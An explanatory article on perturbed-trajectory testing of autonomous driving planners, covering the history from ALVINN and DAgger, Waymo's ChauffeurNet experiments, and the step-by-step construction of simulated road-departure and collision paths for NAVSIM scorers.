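# Testing autonomous driving with perturbed trajectories that leave the road or collide

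## Why driving records lack crashes and what a perturbed trajectory adds

Engineers train and test most autonomous driving systems on recordings of ordinary traffic, which contain almost no crashes. Perturbed-trajectory testing supplies the missing unsafe driving. Engineers take a path that a real car followed, or one that a driving system proposes, and change its position, heading or speed until the car runs off the road, has a collision or comes close to one. They then use the altered path to check whether the system can recover, or whether their simulators and scoring tools detect the danger.

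The *ego vehicle* is the car whose driving system is being tested or trained. Its *planner* decides where the car goes over the next few seconds. In some systems the planner is a separate module that receives a list of lanes and objects from the perception software. In an "end-to-end" system, one neural network turns sensor data into a path, and "planner" refers to the whole network. *Expert driving* is the safe recorded driving, usually a human's, that the planner copies. It learns to do this through *imitation learning*, in which developers pair the sensor data from each recorded moment with what the driver did next and adjust the network until its output matches. Almost all end-to-end planners learn this way, according to *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

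*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives three reasons why recordings lack crashes: crashes are rare on public roads, staging them at scale carries unacceptable risk, and drivers defuse most conflicts before they become crashes. So even when a log contains a dangerous moment, that moment almost always ends safely. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) cites a figure of hundreds of thousands of miles driven before a person observes a traffic incident. By comparison, OpenScene, a widely used public collection, holds 120 hours of driving, which would be 3,600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour.

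Curation removes even more of the bad driving. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind a benchmark of the same name, describes a filter that drops every scene in which the human driver scores below 0.8 out of 1. The filter is meant to remove faulty annotations and ensure that each scene has an acceptable solution, but it would also remove scenes of poor driving. Most recorded driving is uneventful anyway. Before filtering, a planner that only held its speed and heading scored 79% on OpenScene, compared with 91% for the human drivers.

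### How a small error grows

A planner trained only on good driving learns little about recovering from its own errors, so small errors can grow once it controls the car. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second in the middle of its lane, and the planner points it one degree too far to the right. After a second the car is 35 centimetres off centre. The human driver kept to the middle, so the training data contain few camera views from this position and little or nothing about how to steer from it. The planner's next output is therefore less reliable. If the heading error grows to three degrees, the car moves another metre sideways in the following second, which in an ordinary lane puts its wheels over the line, where the camera view is even less like the training data.

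The situations the planner meets when it drives itself differ from those it trained on, which engineers call *distribution shift*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a system has probability ε of making a mistake at each step in situations taken from the expert's driving, its expected number of mistakes over T steps of driving for itself can be as high as T²ε. This is because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability ε each time, and can spoil all the steps that follow, of which there are up to T. At ten decisions a second and one mistake in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes in ten seconds would be 0.01 if mistakes stayed isolated, but up to 1 if they compounded. Over twenty seconds, the figures are 0.02 and up to 4.

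Real planners can do much better than that bound. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured the effect for a planner named garage on turns in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. It checked whether the point each plan would reach after two seconds lay within a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions, 2–3% of plans starting from positions on the human's drive left the corridor, compared with 12% when garage drove on from positions it had reached by itself. The same study found that most planners steer a drifting car back on a straight road, so the spiral is not inevitable.

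More expert driving does not necessarily help. Ross and his co-authors trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Extra laps by the human expert did not improve the controller, because the laps were nearly identical and none contained a recovery.

### What counts as a perturbed trajectory

A *perturbed trajectory* is a recorded or planned path with its position, heading or speed deliberately altered. Moving the car half a metre to the left changes the correct steering, unlike image noise such as blur, glare or random speckle, which changes only the pixels. The move also changes the whole view, so a test on camera images needs a way to produce pictures from a place where no camera was.

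The altered path usually contains what the field calls *non-expert behaviour*, which is anything the demonstrator would not have done, such as braking hard on an empty road. The term comes from *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), which applied it to collisions and off-road driving. Its planner could not learn about either from 30 million examples of expert driving. The term doesn't depend on the driver's experience, so a learner who stays in lane and stops at the lights may be producing good expert driving. The expert need not be a person either. In another of the experiments by Ross and colleagues, on the game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning algorithm with access to the game's internal state.

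### Recovery, avoidance and outcome tests

What a perturbed trajectory can reveal depends on whose path the engineers alter and whose response they judge.

A *recovery test* starts the ego vehicle in a bad position. For example, the car may have drifted half a metre towards a row of parked vehicles and be angled slightly towards them. The planner passes if the car returns to normal driving within a preset time or distance without touching anything or leaving the road. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, requires the car to settle where a human driver would, which need not be the exact centre of the lane.

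In an *avoidance test*, the ego vehicle starts out well and another road user misbehaves. For example, a van that stayed in its lane in the recording might now cut in a few metres ahead. To pass, the ego vehicle must avoid any collision for which it would be at fault, without swerving off the road. HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes, inserts extra vehicles into 81% of its scenarios and in a quarter of all scenarios steers one of them at the ego vehicle. Replaying good driving is not enough, because a replay cannot react to the inserted vehicles. When Gao and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives in HUGSIM, the score fell from 0.88 without the inserted vehicles to 0.15 with them.

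An *outcome test* instead examines the simulator or scorer used to judge planners. Engineers give the tool a path that runs into the back of a bus waiting at a red light. A video simulator passes if its video shows the impact, and a scorer passes if it marks the path as a collision. Both must also report no collision for a harmless path, such as one that stops three metres short of the bus, because otherwise a tool that always predicted a crash would pass. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested existing driving world models, which are learned simulators that generate video of what follows from a chosen path. When started from footage shot moments before real accidents, the models often showed no collision.

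### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In *open-loop* testing, the planner receives recorded sensor data, and engineers compare its output with the recording. The next image is always the one captured by the human-driven car, whatever path the planner chooses. In *closed-loop* testing, the planner's output moves the ego vehicle, and the next image comes from the vehicle's new position. Open-loop testing is cheap and repeatable, but as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, it cannot measure accumulating errors or the planner's ability to recover from them.

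Two platforms, CARLA and NAVSIM, appear throughout this work. CARLA is a driving simulator built on a game engine, which renders an artificial scene from every position the ego vehicle reaches. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), it closes the loop fully, while real data can do so only in part. NAVSIM is a benchmark built on real recordings. The planner receives one recorded moment and commits to a single four-second path, which a simple overhead simulation then scores for collisions, road departures, progress and comfort.

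NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It simulates where a planned path would lead and, unlike older open-loop measures, does not penalise a safe path for differing from the human driver's. In its original version, though, other road users replay their recorded motion whatever the planner does, and the planner never has to deal with the consequences of its own plan.

In comma.ai's experiments, the planner that scored best on recorded driving was the worst at recovering from small position errors. Goff and colleagues compared a planner trained purely by imitation with two that had trained in simulators. On recorded driving, the imitation-trained planner had the lowest average path error, 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. They then ran closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, another simulator, with small offsets in the starting position. The imitation-trained planner returned to a good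 lane position in 5 of 24 scenarios, while each of the others did so in all 24.

Open-loop and closed-loop results still differ widely. Four recent planners in the *LaWanle* study produced successful plans for 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM, but completed only 9–68% of turns in closed-loop simulators, even though the closed-loop rule was more lenient. Open-loop scores are still useful for some purposes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that, within one family of planner designs, open-loop error and closed-loop failures follow a regular curve as data and computing power grow. This relationship does not hold across different designs.

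### From ALVINN to DART

One of the earliest driving networks was trained on positions that a careful driver avoids. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images in which the position and angle of the road varied. The correct output for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, so the off-centre images taught the network to recover. He also warned that a network learning from a human driver would need examples of how to return to the centre after a mistake.

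Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used real camera images instead of the artificial roads of two years earlier. To add examples of the car off the driver's line, he shifted each image in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering for every shift. Each frame yielded fifteen examples, including the original, with a maximum shift of 1.75 metres. The network learned a road from about five minutes of human driving.

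DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and his colleagues presented in 2011, lets the learner drive instead of altering the recorded images. The expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner gets into, and those answers are added to the training data for the next round. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off its track. The drawback for real vehicles is that a half-trained system has to make its mistakes on an actual road.

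In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA went back to altering the view. They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras took real images from off-centre positions, and software warped the images to imitate other shifts and rotations. They labelled each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and buildings.

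In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) added random noise to the demonstrator's commands during recording, so the demonstrator had to keep correcting and the data included those corrections. They matched the amount of noise to the errors they expected from the trained robot. They tested the method on simulated walking figures and a grasping robot, not cars. On the grasping task, it improved performance by 62% on average over plain imitation.

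Pomerleau, Ross, Bojarski and Laskey all wanted better training data. NVIDIA also used its image warping in a test simulator, which reset the virtual car whenever it strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, but the network's own steering produced those offsets. Deliberately displacing the car as a test came much later. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced NAVSIM's second version, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to use shifted viewpoints primarily for evaluation. Their benchmark renders camera views up to two metres to either side of where the human driver would be after four seconds, and scores the path the planner chooses from there.

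## A complete early example, Waymo's ChauffeurNet

In 2018 Bansal and colleagues at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, built a planner called ChauffeurNet and trained it partly on artificial collisions and road departures. ALVINN and NVIDIA's network had learned from displaced views how to return to the middle of the road. The Waymo researchers also wanted their planner to keep clear of other vehicles, and they tested how much the main parts of the training contributed.

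### A scene made of rectangles

ChauffeurNet receives top-down images of the scene instead of camera images. A separate perception system finds the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and software draws them as rectangles on a view 80 metres across, at 20 centimetres per pixel. The ego vehicle stays at a fixed position in this view, with 64 metres visible ahead of it and 40 metres to either side. Other images show the lanes and kerbs, the traffic lights, the speed limits, the intended route and the ego vehicle's positions over the past eight seconds, drawn as a trail of dots. The network outputs ten points, 0.2 seconds apart, for the next two seconds of the vehicle's path. A conventional controller turns those points into steering and braking.

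Perturbing a scene like this is easy. To move the ego vehicle half a metre to the left, software redraws everything else half a metre to the right, and the result is geometrically exact. Bojarski and colleagues had to warp photographs to get the same effect, and the larger the shift or rotation, the more distorted the image became. They drew their shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers.

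Because ChauffeurNet outputs a path, an altered path can serve directly as the new correct answer. If it output steering commands instead, engineers would have to work out the right command for every altered position. Closed-loop testing is also simple, because the simulator can redraw the scene from wherever the planner has taken the car.

However, these perturbations do not test perception. The redrawn scene contains the objects that the perception system detected from the original position, even if one of them would have been hidden from a real car half a metre to the left.

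### Moving the midpoint and bending the path

The method starts with a stretch of recorded driving whose midpoint is the car's current position. Software randomly moves that point by up to 0.5 metres along each axis and turns the car there by up to 60 degrees either way. It keeps the start and end of the stretch fixed and fits a smooth curve through all three points. The part of the curve before the midpoint becomes the car's history, so the car appears to have drifted off its path. The part after the midpoint becomes the path the network should output. The curve always ends where the real driver went, so no human has to supply the right response.

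A filter then throws out curves that bend too sharply to be practical. Bansal and colleagues kept the curves that hit other road users or left the road, since the recordings contained no such cases. Some curves lead to collisions because the curve-fitting doesn't account for obstacles.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 2.0 metres wide and is driving in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, so each lane line is 1.75 metres from the centre. After the largest sideways shift, 0.5 metres, the side nearest the lane line is 1.5 metres from the lane centre, so the whole vehicle is still inside the lane with 25 centimetres to spare.

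Turning the car changes this, because its length starts to count across the lane. For a car of length L and width W at an angle θ to the lane, the distance from its middle to its outermost corner, measured across the lane, is

half-extent = (L/2) sin θ + (W/2) cos θ

At 60 degrees, that comes to 2.4 × 0.87 + 1.0 × 0.5, or about 2.6 metres. Adding the 0.5-metre shift puts the corner about 3.1 metres from the lane centre, 1.3 metres beyond the line. If there is a kerb or a row of parked cars at that distance, the car has hit it.

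In this lane, therefore, a permitted shift alone can't push the car over the line; the car must also turn. A car in the middle of the lane crosses the line once it turns by about 20 degrees, and a car shifted by 0.5 metres crosses it at about 6 degrees. If all shifts and headings in the permitted ranges are equally likely, roughly four in five random draws put a corner of the car over the line.

These figures describe the draws before the curvature filter, which probably removes many of the sharpest turns. Even on a tight circle of 5 metres' radius, a car at 60 degrees to its lane travels another 5 × (1 − cos 60°) = 2.5 metres sideways as it straightens up. At ordinary town speeds the circle would have to be several times larger, and the curve could hardly rejoin the recorded path in time. Bansal and colleagues do not give the filter's threshold, so the share of extreme headings that reached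 the training data is unknown.

Small heading errors can also make recent planners fail. When Gao and colleagues rotated cars by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, three planners failed between a sixth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, each on its vulnerable side. Moving the cars sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

### Penalties for collisions and road departures

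Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the *loss*. ChauffeurNet's imitation losses measure how far its output is from the path it should copy, in position, heading, speed and the area the car covers. They include no extra penalty for a collision, so an error of 30 centimetres towards a wall produces the same loss as an error of 30 centimetres away from it.

Bansal and colleagues therefore added losses for the collision itself and for leaving the road. For each future step k, the network also outputs a heat map Bₖ, which gives the probability that the ego vehicle will cover each pixel (x, y). A second map, Objₖ, has the value 1 wherever another road user will be at that step and 0 elsewhere. A third, Road, is 1 on the road and 0 off it. With W and H now standing for the width and height of the image in pixels, the two losses are

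L_collision = (1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ Bₖ(x, y) · Objₖ(x, y)

L_onroad = (1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ Bₖ(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y))

The collision loss sums the ego vehicle's predicted presence over the pixels that other objects occupy. At 20 centimetres per pixel, the example car covers 240 pixels. If the heat map places the car with certainty in a position where it overlaps a parked car by half a metre along its whole length, the sum is 60. Moving the predicted position half a metre further away reduces the sum to zero. The on-road loss is the same sum over pixels off the road.

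When the network trains only on expert driving, both losses soon stop having any effect. The human driver hit nothing and stayed on the road, so once the network predicts roughly the human's position, the overlaps that these losses penalize are close to zero.

Perturbed examples keep the losses effective throughout training. Suppose the human drove down the middle of the lane past a parked car whose near side was 1.6 metres from the lane centre, leaving a gap of 0.6 metres. Software then moves the ego vehicle 0.5 metres towards the parked car and turns it by 15 degrees, so that its corner is 2.1 metres from the lane centre, about half a metre farther out than the parked car's near side. If the network copies the fitted curve from there, its predicted positions overlap the parked car, and the collision loss trains it to predict positions farther from the car.

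ChauffeurNet has three more of these *environment losses*. One penalises predictions that put any part of the car outside a car-wide strip along the target path, regardless of speed. The other two train the network to predict where other road users will go and which pixels are road.

### Limiting what the planner copies

In the parked car example, the imitation losses reward the network for reproducing a curve that cuts through the car, while the collision loss penalises it for doing so. Even a harmless perturbed curve includes a swerve that the human driver never made.

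Bansal and colleagues dealt with this partly by giving errors on perturbed examples a tenth of the weight of errors on real ones, to avoid teaching "a propensity for perturbed driving". This limits the damage from copying bad curves, but the network also learns less about the collision, and the two kinds of loss still conflict.

*Imitation dropout* switches off the imitation losses for a random half of all training examples, leaving only the environment losses. Training then pushes the network much less strongly to follow the curve through the parked car, although the strip loss still does so to some extent.

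*Past-motion dropout* addresses a different problem, in which the planner predicts what the driver will do from what the driver was just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a car waiting at a red light. A network that repeats the previous action is right at every moment except when the light turns green and the driver pulls away. It scores almost perfectly on the recording, but on the road it would never move off. ChauffeurNet could have had the same problem at stop signs. In the recordings, the car's past positions already show it slowing down before it stops, so the network could learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. When the network drives by itself, no human driver slows the car first, so it would run the sign.

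To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues erased the trail in half of the training examples and left only the current position, so that the network had to learn from the rest of the scene when to stop. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites a driving experiment in which other researchers had found the same weakness. Access to past positions improved the score on held-out recordings but made the actual driving worse.

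All five versions of ChauffeurNet in the main experiments used past-motion dropout, so those experiments do not show how much it helped. Wen and colleagues tried a version of it on six simulated robots, and five of them did worse than with plain imitation from the same history. They point out that the method was designed for a shortcut confined to one simple input, whereas their robots' past actions were spread through many measurements. The underlying problem persists. According to *DriveMLP* (2026), the planner Diffusion Planner loses nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop driving when it receives extra inputs about the ego vehicle's state.

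### Five planners on sixty scenarios

To separate the effects of these methods, Bansal and colleagues trained five planners, M0 to M4, on data from about 60 days of expert driving, excluding highways and long stops. M0 learned by imitation with past-motion dropout. M1 added the perturbed paths, and M2 also added the environment losses. M3 was M2 with half the weight on imitation, and M4 was M2 with imitation dropout instead.

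All five did well in closed-loop simulation on simple tasks such as stopping at signs and red lights and following a lane. The researchers then built three harder sets of 20 scenarios each:

- **Parked car.** A vehicle stands on the right shoulder of a two-way street, and the planner should steer round it. The set combines four locations with five starting speeds.
- **Recovery.** The ego vehicle approaches a bend from a position off the lane centre, pointing in the wrong direction. The offset, heading error and speed vary.
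- **Slow car.** A slower vehicle is ahead on a straight road, and the planner should slow down and follow it.

| Planner | Parked car: passed / hit it / got stuck | Recovery: recovered / got stuck | Slow car: slowed / hit it / got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0, imitation only | 4 / 10 / 6 | 0 / 20 | 15 / 0 / 5 |
| M1, with perturbed paths | 11 / 9 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M2, with environment losses | 8 / 12 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
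| M3, with half the imitation weight | 11 / 9 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| M4, with imitation dropout | 18 / 2 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 17 / 1 / 2 |

The recovery results are the clearest evidence for perturbed training. M0 failed in all 20 scenarios. Adding perturbed paths, without changing the losses, let M1 recover in the ten scenarios with lower starting speeds. M3 and M4 also recovered at the higher speeds. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the environment losses having more influence when training relied less on imitation.

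Perturbed paths did less to prevent collisions. M1 got past the parked car more often than M0, mainly because it no longer got stuck behind the car, but it still hit the car nine times, compared with ten for M0. Adding the environment losses at full imitation weight didn't help either, and M2 had 12 collisions. Three more collisions than M1 are too few to show that the losses did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit until M4, which hit the parked car only twice.

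M4 did much better than M3 on one set of scenarios, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. M4's training switched imitation off for half of the examples, while M3's halved its weight on all of them, so the average weight was the same. M3 did better on the slow-car set, slowing down in all 20 scenarios, compared with 17 for M4. In the two with the greatest speed difference, M4 tried to go round the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. Training that made the planner better at passing a stationary car may also have made it too ready to pass a moving one.

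Each set had 20 scenarios, so a single scenario changes the result by five percentage points. If the runs were independent samples, two collisions in 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%, but they were not independent, because the parked-car set used only four locations. The 10% is also not an absolute failure rate, because some starting speeds left too little time to steer round the parked car, and the researchers had no ideal driver to show how many of the 20 scenarios were solvable.

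Bansal and colleagues also checked whether M4 was stopping because of stop signs and other vehicles. They ran it through 20 scenarios with stop signs and again with the signs erased, then did the same with other vehicles in another 20 scenarios. Every time, M4 stopped for the sign or stopped vehicle when it was present and drove on when it was erased.

### A lower error and worse driving

In open-loop testing, M0 had a lower error than M4, although it drove much worse. The researchers gave both planners 10,000 examples of expert driving and measured error as the distance between each planner's points and the human's.

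M0 was trained to match the human driver, which is what this test measures. M4's training put only half as much weight on imitation and also taught it to avoid collisions and recover from bad positions. These changes don't improve its score on recordings in which the car is never in a bad position. They help only in closed-loop driving, where small errors can grow.

ChauffeurNet used perturbed paths mainly as training data, but also for a second open-loop test. On recordings altered with the perturbation method, M0 had larger errors than M1, and in the published examples it veered off where M1 returned to the original path. This test can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up on ordinary recordings. However, it favours M1, which was trained on the same kind of curve that counts as correct in the test. A planner that returned to the lane safely by another route would score worse. The 20 closed-loop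 recovery scenarios are better evidence because they test whether the car gets back, whichever curve it follows.

### On the test track and after

Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018), a blog post about the work, reports that the researchers also replaced the usual planner in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan with M4. On the company's private test track, the minivan followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. This showed that a planner trained on redrawn scenes could control a physical vehicle. The published account describes ordinary manoeuvres and gives no failure rates, so it provides little evidence about recovery or collision avoidance on a real road.

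ChauffeurNet was a research system, while the planner in Waymo's vehicles at the time combined machine learning with explicit reasoning. Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that ChauffeurNet was "not yet fully competitive" with conventional motion planning. It sometimes got stuck when edging round obstacles at low speed, or planned turns too wide for the road. It could not handle U-turns, and its limited view made it hard to merge at T-junctions. The researchers expected that a planner would need to practise in simulation with realistic traffic to handle situations that depend on how other drivers respond, such as merging.

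Zhou, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu later reused the method in *Exploring Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving with Feedback Synthesizer and Differentiable Rasterization* (2021). Combining random perturbations with similar losses raised their planner's pass rate on 70 simulated scenarios from 16% to 54%, but made the ride less comfortable. They also noted that random shifts and rotations produce many positions the planner would never get into by itself, and can miss the ones it does get into. Adding examples that started from the planner's own mistakes to an otherwise identical system raised the pass rate from 56% to 70%.

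## Building an unsafe path step by step

ChauffeurNet's engineers left it to chance which altered paths would end in a collision. Some tests need more control. To find out whether a scorer can tell a car with a wheel over the kerb from one that just clears it, engineers need both paths, and they need to know how far each one is from the kerb. So they pick the violation first and work back to the path:

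1. Choose a base path, usually the one the human drove.
2. Choose the violation, such as leaving the road on the right or hitting the vehicle in front.
3. Displace the path towards that violation.
4. Make the displaced path drivable, with a smooth start and headings that match the direction of travel.
5. Simulate a car following the path.
6. Measure how far the simulated car is from the violation, and label the path.

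Li and colleagues built paths in this way to train a scorer. Many recent planners propose several paths, and a scorer picks the one to drive. A scorer trained only on those proposals gets few examples close to a violation, because most proposals are safe and overlap heavily. In NAVSIM's training scenes, 8.4% of the paths from the planner MeanFuser and 16.6% of those from DiffusionDrive led to a collision, and similar shares left the road. For each scene, Li and colleagues added up to eight altered copies of the human driver's path, four moving towards the edge of the road and four towards the vehicle ahead.

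### The base path and its margin

A human path makes a good base because it fits the scene and is usually safe, but engineers still have to check it. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2024) reports that before filtering, human drivers passed the benchmark's road-departure check only 97.0% of the time. It attributes some of the failures to the simulator's slightly oversized outline of the car, which can put a corner off the road when the real car was on it. If the unaltered path already fails, engineers can't attribute the altered copy's failure to the displacement. NAVSIM's filtered training set avoids this problem because every human path in it passes.

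Each path in NAVSIM has eight points, half a second apart, each with a position and a heading. The *margin* is the signed distance between the path and a violation. For road departures, Li and colleagues measure the margin from the corner of the car that comes closest to the edge of the drivable area at any of the eight points. A margin of +0.5 metres means this corner is half a metre inside the edge, and −0.2 metres means it is 20 centimetres outside. NAVSIM's drivable area includes every lane, junction and parking area, so crossing a lane line does not count as leaving the road.

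For collisions with the vehicle ahead, the margin is the smallest gap between that vehicle and the ego vehicle's front bumper.

### Bending the path towards the edge of the road

The altered path has to start where the car is, so the displacement must grow from zero. Li and colleagues control this with a ramp, a function of the distance s along the human's path:

w(s) = u²(3 − 2u), where u = s/10 m, capped between 0 and 1

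The ramp w(s) is 0 at the car, 0.5 after 5 metres and 1 from 10 metres onwards. It is flat at both ends, so the path has no kink where the displacement begins or where it reaches its full size. To build an altered path, software moves each point towards the nearest edge of the road by a chosen shift d multiplied by w(s). It finds this direction once per scene, at the place where the human driver came closest to the edge.

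The size of the shift depends on the margin the engineers want. Li and colleagues set four targets for each scene: a near miss that keeps 30% of the human's margin, up to 0.80 metres, and three violations that go beyond the edge by 10%, 25% and 50% of that margin.

Suppose the human drove along a straight kerb with a margin of 1.6 metres. To put a corner of the car 0.16 metres over the kerb, the path must shift towards it by 1.6 + 0.16 = 1.76 metres. The same calculation gives the other shifts.

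| Path | Target margin | Shift 5 m ahead | Shift from 10 m onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | +0.48 m | 0.56 m | 1.12 m |
| Slight departure | −0.16 m | 0.88 m | 1.76 m |
| Medium departure | −0.40 m | 1.00 m | 2.00 m |
| Large departure | −0.80 m | 1.20 m | 2.40 m |

Percentages alone would make the departures too small in very narrow places and too large in very wide ones. If the human passed 0.7 metres from the kerb, 10% would be only 7 centimetres, and the simulated car might never cross the kerb. If the human had 5 metres to spare, 50% would put the car 2.5 metres off the road, which any scorer could detect. The three departures therefore have lower limits of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60 metres and upper limits of 0.40, 0.80 and 1.40 metres.

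Subtraction gives the right shift only when the kerb is straight and the car is parallel to it. In a bend, or where the road narrows, the margin changes less regularly, so software tries a series of shifts, measures the margin each one produces and finds where the results cross the target. If shifts of 1.7 and 1.8 metres gave margins of −0.10 and −0.20 metres, it would choose 1.76 metres for a target of −0.16. When several shifts reach the target, the software takes the smallest, which keeps the path close to the boundary. It drops the path if no shift reaches the target.

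### Advancing the car towards the vehicle ahead

The other four copies keep to the human's route but put the car farther along it at each moment. A point at distance s moves to s + d·w(s). Because the route is the same, the car's compliance with the rules on staying on the road, keeping to the lane and driving in the right direction doesn't change, so any new violation comes from its timing. If the car runs past the end of the recorded path, it continues straight ahead.

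The target gaps are +0.5, −0.2, −0.6 and −1.0 metres in every scene. If a human driver travels 20 metres in four seconds and stops 4 metres behind a stationary van, the altered cars must travel 3.5, 4.2, 4.6 and 5.0 metres farther in the same time. The second one ends with its bumper 20 centimetres inside the van. NAVSIM counts only collisions it classifies as the ego vehicle's fault, which include any impact with the front of the car.

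Li and colleagues also require that no altered path be longer than the longest one the planner proposed for that scene. If that limit were 24.5 metres in the van example, the first two copies would be allowed and the last two rejected. The rule keeps the scorer's training paths similar to those it will later score. It also means the method produces few rear-end collisions in scenes where the planner is already cautious.

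A near miss can pass one rule and fail another. NAVSIM checks separately whether the car would hit something within 0.9 seconds if it held its speed and heading. A car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops half a metre behind the van avoids the collision, but it fails this check because, just before it stops, it is about 0.7 seconds from impact at its current speed. Engineers therefore need a separate label for each rule, and Li and colleagues use nine.

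### The kinematic bicycle model

So far the altered path is only a row of points, and a car may not be able to follow them. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that nuPlan, the simulator and dataset from which NAVSIM's recordings come, accepts any sequence of positions from a planner but then has a controller drive a simulated car along it, partly to prevent planners from gaining an advantage from impossible movements. NAVSIM does the same: it fills in the path to ten points a second, computes the acceleration and steering needed to follow it, and moves the car with a *kinematic bicycle model*.

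The model replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel in the middle of the axle. *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (2021) gives its equations, in which (x, y) is the position of the rear wheel, θ the car's heading, v its speed, φ the angle of the front wheel and L now the distance between the axles:

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ

According to the first two equations, the rear wheel always moves in the direction the car is pointing. The third gives how fast the car turns, which increases with speed v and steering angle φ and decreases with the length of the car. In nuPlan, the controller chooses the acceleration, which changes v, and the steering rate, which changes φ.

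A car with 3 metres between its axles is travelling at 10 metres per second with its front wheels turned by 2 degrees. It turns at (10/3) × tan 2° radians per second, or about 6.7 degrees per second, and after one second it has moved 58 centimetres sideways. The car has to turn to move sideways, so it can't follow a path that slides towards the kerb while it faces straight ahead.

The equations ignore tyre grip because they assume the wheels never slip. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) calls the bicycle model a good approximation at low speeds. At higher speeds the fixed 10-metre ramp becomes a problem. The largest shift in the kerb example, 2.40 metres, begins with a curve with a radius of about 7 metres. Following that curve at 5 metres per second takes a sideways acceleration of 3.6 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible. At 10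 metres per second it takes 14.4, about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary tyres would slide. The model doesn't account for sliding, so a realistic test at higher speeds needs a longer ramp or a separate limit on sideways acceleration.

### Tracking can hide a violation or create one

The controller that follows the path in NAVSIM is a *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. It starts from the inputs that would follow the path exactly and adds a correction proportional to the car's deviation:

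input = planned input − K × (actual state − planned state)

The gains K balance staying close to the path against keeping the corrections small. Their calculation treats the car's motion near the path as linear. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that this approximation holds only for modest deviations. After a large deviation, the car may recover slowly, end up on a different course or fail to recover.

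Because of this trade-off, the simulated car doesn't follow the drawn path exactly, and a few centimetres can change the label. At 3 metres per second, a four-second path is 12 metres long. The ramp takes up the first 10 metres, which leaves the car 0.7 seconds at the full shift. Suppose the drawn path puts a corner of the car 7 centimetres over the kerb, but the car is still 10 centimetres short of the full shift when the path ends. The corner then stays 3 centimetres inside the road, and the simulator records safe driving for a path that was drawn to leave the road. Li and colleagues set a lower limit of 15 centimetres on how far the drawn path crosses the kerb, and at that limit the same car would end up 5 centimetres over it.

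Tracking errors can also take the car off the road when the path itself is safe. *CaRL* (2025) compares three ways of replaying human drives in nuPlan. When the simulator placed the car exactly on the recorded path, it stayed in the drivable area in 99.46% of scenes. With the standard LQR controller, it did so in 97.94%, so the controller caused roughly three-quarters of the apparent road departures. A more accurate version that repeats the LQR calculation several times kept the car in the drivable area in 99.55% of scenes.

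The choice of controller affects overall scores enough to matter when comparing planners. In *CaRL*, the human drives scored 93.53 with the standard controller and 96.39 with exact tracking. On a set of harder scenes in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the scores were 85.96 and 91.61. Changing to the more accurate controller raised the score by 4.07% in *RAD-LAD* (2026). A path built with one controller may therefore have a different margin under another, so engineers should build and test with the same one.

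The tracker's corrections are sometimes useful. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* describes training planners from randomly displaced starting positions to follow either the human's original path or a smooth route back to it that an optimiser had calculated. In closed-loop tests, one planner scored 85.99 after training on the original path and 81.35 after training on the calculated route. This may be because the calculated route doesn't resemble human driving, while the tracker can easily correct a small gap at the start of the human's path.

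### Checking the finished path

The most important check is to measure the path that the simulated car drove, not the one that software drew. Li and colleagues do this within the search. For each trial shift, the controller and bicycle model drive the path, and software measures the margin on the result. If tracking removes an excursion, the shift has not reached its target, and the search tries a larger one.

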